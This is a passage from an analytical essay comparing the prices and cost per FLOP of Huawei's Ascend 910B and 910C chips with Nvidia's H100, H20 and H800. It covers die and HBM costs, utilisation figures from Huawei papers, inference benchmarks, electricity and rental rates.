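These yields apply to chips from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Patel and colleagues argued in April 2025 that the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies came from TSMC instead, and that every chip that the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others had acquired contained TSMC dies. They estimated that Huawei obtained about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. If those wafers yielded the 2.9 million dies that SemiAnalysis counts, each die cost about $170, and the two in a 910C cost about $345, less than 3% of the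 card's price in early 2026.

Memory costs far more. SemiAnalysis's stockpile figures imply eight stacks of HBM per 910C, which matches the card's 128 GB if each stack holds 16 GB. Epoch AI puts the usual price of HBM at $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so one card's memory would cost $1,300 to $2,600 on the open market. If the grey market charged three times as much, it would cost $3,800 to $7,700, or between a quarter and nearly half of the card's September 2026 price.

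The rise in the 910C's price is at least consistent with this. Spread over 128 GB, an extra 20,000 yuan is about $23 per gigabyte, more than the whole open-market price. But part of the rise may be profit. A card built with stockpiled memory cost Huawei no more to make than before, though a seller can still charge its replacement cost. These figures also leave out packaging, the circuit board, testing and design, so they aren't a full production cost.

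### Why the 910C sold for less than the 910B

At the start of 2026, a buyer could get a 910C for 90,000 yuan, 25% less than the 910B's 2024 price of 120,000 yuan, even though the 910C has twice as many dies and twice the memory. The 90,000 yuan was almost certainly for a complete card, although some of Huawei's documents count each die as a processor, which could make it the price of half a card. In that case, a full card would have cost 180,000 yuan, and the 384 cards in a CloudMatrix about $9.5 million, more than the reported price of the whole system. Sales of 653,000 cards at 180,000 yuan each would also have brought in more than twice Huawei's reported chip revenue for 2025.

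A difference in the type of buyer is a more plausible explanation. The 2024 prices for the 910B came from distributors, while Reuters didn't specify in 2026 who was selling the 910C or in what quantity. Large customers can pay much less than the market price, as the accounts of Huawei's rival Cambricon suggest. Epoch AI used the company's reported revenue and unit sales to calculate an average price of 58,760 yuan for its Siyuan 590 chip in 2025, which was 2% to 27% below the market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan reported in the press. A discount at the top of that range would account for the whole gap between 120,000 and 90,000 yuan, although it wouldn't explain why a card with twice the hardware didn't cost more before the discount.

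Production also became cheaper and grew much larger. Higher yields lowered the cost of the dies from SMIC, and Huawei could spread its design costs over more cards. By September 2025 it had deployed more than 300 of its 384-card systems for over 20 customers, according to Zhang's *华为全联接大会* (2025). TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported that a year later the company put the number of 910C systems at more than 1,000. If those also had 384 cards each, they contained at least 384,000 cards. Larger supply doesn't by itself force a seller to cut prices, but buyers in 2024 were competing for a chip in short supply.

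The 950PR may also have pushed the 910C's price down. At 60,000 yuan, it gave customers who mainly run models a cheaper Huawei chip, and an older chip usually loses value when its successor arrives. That effect can't have lasted long, since the 910C's price rose and its stock ran out within months. Lower costs and better terms for large buyers seem the most likely causes, but no source compares the two chips' prices for the same buyer, order size and date, so we don't know how much each cause contributed.

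### The H100: one chip, several averages

The broadest evidence for the H100's price comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, outside China for $100 billion. That is an average of $25,000 per chip. Both numbers look rounded, so the actual average could be quite different. It would be $30,000 if Nvidia sold 3.5 million chips for $105 billion, and $21,100 if it sold 4.5 million for $95 billion.

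Epoch AI checked the total against Nvidia's accounts and got about $126 billion of Hopper revenue, which suggests an average closer to $30,000. Some of the difference may come from servers, software or cheaper chips that Epoch AI's method counts as Hopper sales. Its compilation also includes the following estimates.

| Date | What the price covers | Dollars per card |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cards within an eight-card server, SemiAnalysis estimate | 24,400 |
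| May 2023 | The whole server, SemiAnalysis estimate | about 34,000 |
| March 2024 | Analysts' range reported by CNBC, card or server not stated | 25,000–40,000 |
| September 2024 | Card after recent price cuts, SemiAnalysis estimate | 20,000–23,000 |
| 2025 | Whole server for the largest cloud companies, SemiAnalysis estimate | about 23,700 |
| Various | Whole server, public price listings | about 35,000 |

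Much of the spread comes from mixing card prices with server prices. In 2023 the rest of the server added nearly $10,000 per card, enough to raise a price in the mid-$20,000s to the mid-$30,000s. Prices also vary by buyer, and in 2025 the largest cloud companies paid about a third less for a server than publicly listed prices. If a server costs 38% more than its cards, their price would imply only about $17,000 per card.

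Huang's average also includes the H200, which has more memory. Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory could add about $4,000 to the price. Nvidia has never published the share of H200s, but if they made up half of the 4 million chips, an overall average of $25,000 would mean about $23,000 for an H100, the top of SemiAnalysis's range for late 2024.

Epoch AI's price ranges, $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025, are higher because it uses them to convert Nvidia's revenue into a number of chips, so they allow for H200s and some server revenue. In a separate analysis of price-performance, Epoch AI used a retail price of $44,000 for the H100, which is 76% above Huang's average. Retail prices apply to customers who buy a few cards from a reseller. For a large purchase outside China, $20,000 to $25,000 per card is better supported. Using $44,000 would make the H100 look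 far more expensive than it was for the companies that bought most of them.

### What an H100 would have cost in China

The H800 was the closest lawful equivalent of the H100 in China. Nvidia made it compliant mainly by slowing the connections between chips, so it is a reasonable stand-in for pricing raw computing power. Asia Financial reported a launch price of about 2 million yuan for an eight-card server, which comes to 250,000 yuan per card, or roughly $35,000. Removing the 38% server premium leaves about 181,000 yuan, or $25,000.

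Chinese buyers paid about as much for the H800 as others paid for the full H100. SemiAnalysis put the price of an H100 server at about $270,000 in 2023, compared with roughly $280,000 for the H800 server.

Grey-market prices are much less certain. Epoch AI cites an article that gives "street" prices of $35,000 to $69,000 for an H800, and considers the upper end almost certainly unrepresentative. The lower end equals the launch price of a card plus its share of a server, so even that may include more than the card. For a Chinese buyer without legal supply, $35,000 is a usable lower estimate, but there is too little evidence to estimate a typical price above it.

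## Calculating and checking the cost per FLOP

At distributors' asking prices in May 2024, peak computing capacity cost about $44 per TFLOP/s for the Ascend 910B and $93 for the H20. For the 910C, it cost about $22 in September 2026. The H100 figure is either $25 or $44, depending on which published price is used, and that choice largely determines whether Huawei's chips look cheap or expensive. The cost per operation actually performed also depends on utilisation and, to a lesser extent, on electricity.

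### Dollars per TFLOP/s

The table divides each price by the chip's dense 16-bit peak rate and, in the last column, by its memory bandwidth.

| Card | Date | Kind of price | Price ($) | Peak rate (TFLOP/s) | $ per TFLOP/s | $ per TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | May 2024 | Distributor's quote | 16,600 | 376 | 44 | 10,400 |
| H20 | May 2024 | Distributor's quote | 13,800 | 148 | 93 | 3,500 |
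| H20 | Before April 2025 | Reported selling price | 10,000–12,000 | 148 | 68–81 | 2,500–3,000 |
| 910C | August 2024 | Implied by order talks | 28,600 | 752 | 38 | 8,900 |
| 910C | April 2025 | Share of a CloudMatrix 384 | 20,800 | 752 | 28 | 6,500 |
| 910C | Start of 2026 | Reported selling price | 12,900 | 752 | 17 | 4,000 |
| 910C | September 2026 | Reported selling price | 16,400 | 752 | 22 | 5,100 |
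| H100 | 2022 | Original retail price | 44,000 | 989 | 44 | 13,100 |
| H100 | Late 2025 | Average of Nvidia's sales | 25,000 | 989 | 25 | 7,500 |

If the 910C peaks at 800 TFLOP/s instead of 752, its cost at the price from the 2024 order talks falls from $38 to $36 per TFLOP/s. The choice of 910B variant matters more. With its price held fixed, a 910B costs $52 per TFLOP/s if it peaks at 320 TFLOP/s, $41.50 if it peaks at 400, and $59 for the slowest documented variant, which peaks at 280. The ranking stays the same, because even the fastest 910B costs far more per TFLOP/s than an H100 at $25,000, and even the slowest costs far less than an H20.

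Rows from different years are harder to compare. In September 2024, after price cuts, an H100 cost $20,000 to $23,000 outside China, or $20 to $23 per TFLOP/s. That was about half the 910B's cost per TFLOP/s four months earlier.

### Epoch AI's finding of equal price-performance

In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI found that the 910B and the H100 had equal price-performance, at 22 GFLOP/s per dollar. They used 376 TFLOP/s and a price of 120,000 yuan for the 910B, and 989 TFLOP/s and the original retail price of $44,000 for the H100. They give the 910B's dollar price as about $16,000, which would result in 23.5 GFLOP/s per dollar. The published figure of 22 fits a price closer to $16,900.

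The result depends on the H100's price. At $25,000, the H100 delivers 40 GFLOP/s per dollar, nearly 1.8 times as much as the 910B. The two chips cost the same per FLOP when an H100 costs about $43,700, and most large buyers outside China paid much less than that. Blablová and Rahman's comparison also favours Huawei because it treats the chips as 2022 releases but uses a 2024 price for the 910B, and the H100 had become much cheaper by then.

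For buyers in China, the finding may still be roughly right, though for a different reason. The break-even price falls inside the H800's reported grey-market range of $35,000 to $69,000. An H800 cost $35 per TFLOP/s at the bottom of that range, less than a 910B, and $70 at the top.

Blablová and Rahman add that the 910B's slower memory and chip-to-chip connections made it less useful than the H100 for large modern workloads. Their table also covers newer chips, listing 29 GFLOP/s per dollar for the 910C and 64 for Nvidia's B200, released the same year. Based on an estimated price, the B200 costs about $16 per TFLOP/s, less than half as much as the 910C.

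### The claimed saving of 60 to 70%

In April 2025, TrendForce's *Decoding Huawei’s DeepSeek All-in-One Machine* relayed reports more favorable to Huawei, in which Ascend machines sold with models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek cost 60 to 70% less than an H100 "solution". The Ascend machines for both training and inference (running a finished model) cost from 2 million to over 10 million yuan, and the H100 system about 20 million.

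Those prices imply savings of 50% to 90%, but the article doesn't give the number of Ascend or Nvidia cards. An eight-card H800 server cost about 2 million yuan at launch, so 20 million yuan would have bought about ten. The Ascend machines may be cheaper mainly because they contain fewer chips.

The performance figures are inconsistent too. TrendForce credits the 910C with up to 320 TFLOP/s and with 60 to 70% of the H100's performance, but 320 is only 32% of the H100's 989 TFLOP/s. It is also less than half of the 910C's actual peak of 752 TFLOP/s, and falls within the range of the 910B variants. This error can reverse the cost comparison. If an Ascend machine cost 65% less than an H100 machine with the same number of cards, it would cost 8% more per TFLOP/s at 320 TFLOP/s per card, but 54% less at 752.

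The saving is smaller for complete systems. A 910C's share of a CloudMatrix 384 cost $28 per TFLOP/s in April 2025, 22% less than an H100's share of a server at public list prices, which cost about $35. The largest cloud companies paid only about $24 per TFLOP/s for the H100, so the 910C offered no saving over what they paid.

### Cost per FLOP delivered

The cost of the work a chip actually does is:

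cost per FLOP delivered = price ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × seconds of working life)

Four years is about 126 million seconds. In that time, a 910B at 30% utilisation would perform 376 × 10^12 × 0.30 × 1.26 × 10^8 ≈ 1.42 × 10^22 FLOP. At a price of $16,600, that is about $1.17 per 10^18 FLOP. On the same assumptions, the cost per 10^18 FLOP is $2.46 for an H20 at its May 2024 price, $0.67 for an H100 at $25,000, and $0.58 for a 910C at its September 2026 price.

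Published utilisation figures for Ascend chips vary widely, so equal utilisation is only a convenient assumption. Huawei's best figure comes from *Pangu Ultra* (2025), which describes training a 135-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend processors. Each had 64 GB of memory, which matches the 910B. The engineers reached 43% utilisation by dividing the work carefully among the chips, then more than 52% by merging calculation and communication steps. The model was dense, so it used all its parameters for every token, which makes the work regular and easy to schedule.

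Most leading models now use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. This design requires chips to exchange more data, and some wait while others finish. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei reported 30% utilisation for such a model on about 6,000 Ascend processors, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 before optimisation.

The 30% figure may be too high. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, and Zuo and colleagues report that the model has 39 billion active parameters. The usual approximation for training, six operations per active parameter per token, yields about 57 TFLOP/s per processor, or 15% of the 376 TFLOP/s peak. The approximation leaves out some of the work, including attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones), and Huawei may have divided by a lower peak rate, so the 15% and 30% figures don't necessarily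 conflict.

Utilisation figures like these usually exclude time lost to failures and restarts. Cunningham (2026) accounts for that time in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, which estimates how the Chinese delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, probably of the 910B class. Cunningham multiplied Huawei's 30% utilisation figure by the assumed share of elapsed time in which the cluster made progress, 40 to 75%, to get 12 to 22.5% of peak.

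| Basis for the estimate | Utilisation | 910B, $ per 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, optimised (*Pangu Ultra*) | 52% | 0.67 |
| Dense model, baseline (*Pangu Ultra*) | 43% | 0.81 |
| Mixture of experts, optimised (*Pangu Ultra MoE*) | 30% | 1.17 |
| Mixture of experts, baseline (*Pangu Ultra MoE*) | 18.9% | 1.85 |
| Mixture of experts with lost time (Cunningham) | 12–22.5% | 1.55–2.91 |

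The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of more than four, which is more than plausible estimates of the 910B's 2024 price differ. To match an H100 bought for $25,000 on cost per FLOP, a 910B would need about 1.75 times the H100's utilisation. But in Cunningham's model, Nvidia's newer GB300 has three to five times the raw computing power of an Ascend 910C or 950DT and eight to ten times the training throughput, which implies that the Ascend chips have lower utilisation than Nvidia's.

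### What inference tests add

Huawei's chips come closer to Nvidia's in inference, but the results are inconsistent. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*, researchers at DeepSeek found that a 910C reached 60% of the H100's performance. The article doesn't describe the model, the batch size or the software. If the figure holds, a 910C is worth buying at up to 60% of the H100's price, or $15,000 if an H100 costs $25,000. The 910C's price rose past that limit in 2026, from $12,900 at the start of the year to $16,400 by September.

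Blablová and Rahman convert the 60% into about 593 TFLOP/s, or roughly 80% of the 910C's peak, by taking 60% of the H100's theoretical maximum. That is probably too high, because the H100 achieved only 700 to 750 TFLOP/s in tests they also cite. 60% of that is 420 to 450 TFLOP/s, or 56 to 60% of the 910C's peak.

Zuo and colleagues report a much better result for DeepSeek's R1 model on a CloudMatrix 384. Each 910C processed 5,655 input tokens per second and generated 1,943 tokens per second, about 90% of the H100's 6,288 and 2,172. The H100 figures come from published tests of other software. DeepSeek's own best results on the H800 were higher, and the 910C would reach 72% of them for input and 84% for output.

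At 90%, the break-even price rises to $22,500. But this performance required a CloudMatrix 384 and software that Huawei had tuned for one model, so an ordinary buyer may get less. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, only partly matches the features of the Nvidia version, and that how closely it matches them depends on the release.

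### Cost per unit of memory bandwidth

The H20 looks like the most expensive chip per TFLOP/s but the cheapest per TB/s of memory bandwidth. In May 2024, its bandwidth cost about $3,500 per TB/s, a third of the 910B's $10,400. Which measure matters depends on how many operations a workload performs per byte read from memory.

When a model generates text for one user with 16-bit parameters, the chip reads two bytes per parameter and performs about two operations with them, a multiplication and an addition, or about one operation per byte. If the chip serves 50 users in one batch, it reads each parameter once and uses it 50 times, which raises the ratio to about 50 operations per byte. An H20 can perform 37 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, and a 910B can perform 235. The H20 is 2.5 times as fast when the workload requires fewer than 37 operations per byte, because memory bandwidth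 then limits both chips. Above 235 operations per byte, computing speed limits both, and the 910B is 2.5 times as fast.

At the May 2024 prices, the 910B and H20 offer equal value at about 110 operations per byte. By this simple count, the H20 is cheaper for generating text in batches of fewer than about 110 users. Its advantage grows in long conversations, because the chip must also read each user's stored context separately. The 910B is cheaper for training and for processing long prompts, where the chip handles many tokens at once. Simulations in *Pangu Ultra MoE* likewise found that computing speed usually limits training and memory access usually limits inference.

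Response time also affects the choice, because faster answers require smaller batches. When Zuo and colleagues tightened the limit from 50 to 15 milliseconds per token, the batch on each 910C shrank from 96 to 8 and its output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second, so the hardware cost per token rose 3.6-fold. The bandwidth column matters more for a buyer who promises quick responses.

The 910C costs less per TB/s than the 910B. At its September 2026 price, it cost $5,100 per TB/s. That was about a third less per TB/s than an H100 priced at $25,000, but more than an H20 before April 2025.

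### Electricity

*Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kW, including networking and storage, or 1.46 kW per card. It also gives a 2025 electricity price of $56 per megawatt-hour in some regions of China. At that price, running one card continuously for four years would cost about $2,900, or 17% of the 910C's September 2026 price. At 30% utilisation, power would add roughly $0.10 per 10^18 FLOP to the $0.58 for the card. At the 2022 average of $90.70 per megawatt-hour, it would add $0.16. These figures exclude the cost of cooling the building.

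Patel and colleagues calculated that the CloudMatrix 384 uses 2.5 times as much power per FLOP as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system of 72 newer chips, but they argued that China is short of chips rather than power. The cost figures support their argument, because with Tom's Hardware's slightly lower ratio of 2.3, the extra electricity costs only about $0.05 per 10^18 FLOP at the 2025 price.

### Hourly costs and rents

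Hourly prices provide a way to check the cost per FLOP without relying on Huawei's test results. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group published what it considered fair hourly costs for five unnamed accelerators. Three of them have specifications that closely match those of chips in the table above.

| Likely chip | Peak rate (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Yuan per hour | Yuan per 10^18 FLOP at peak |
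|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 370 | 64 | 7.00 | 5.3 |
| H100 or H800 | 989 | 80 | 27.50 | 7.7 |
| H20 | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | 10.7 |

At Ant's rates, the H20 costs twice as much per operation as the 910B, almost exactly the ratio from the May 2024 card prices. The H100 costs 47% more per operation than the 910B at Ant's rates, but 43% less at a purchase price of $25,000. If hourly costs rise in proportion to card prices, Ant's figure implies an H100 price of about $65,000, near the top of the grey-market range. Ant's rate probably reflects how scarce the chip was in China.

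Ant also estimated that training its Ling-Plus model on a trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on the H100-like chip and 5.08 million, or 20% less, on lower-specification hardware. Since the model has 28.8 billion active parameters, these costs imply utilisation of about 21% for the H100-like chip, and 18% for the cheaper hardware if it was all of the 910B type. Both figures are well below the 30% in the worked example, and the small gap between them suggests that the 910B's disadvantage in training can be modest.

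By July 2026, 910B servers were renting for much less. SMM's lowest quote was 2.34 yuan per card-hour, and two others were 2.61 and 3.82. At 30% utilisation and 376 TFLOP/s, these rents work out to $0.86 to $1.40 per 10^18 FLOP, a range that includes the $1.17 calculated from the purchase price. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because rent also covers the rest of the server and usually electricity, which the $1.17 leaves out.

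At the lowest quoted rent, an owner would need almost six years of continuous rental to recover the price of a 120,000-yuan card, not counting electricity and the rest of the server. To recover it in four years with those costs included, the owner could have paid only about 55,000 yuan for the card. That is $22 per TFLOP/s, the same as a 910C in September 2026. SMM reported weak demand for the 910B2, partly because customers couldn't easily connect servers in a distant data centre to their own clusters. The rent may therefore understate what the chip is worth to a buyer who can use it.
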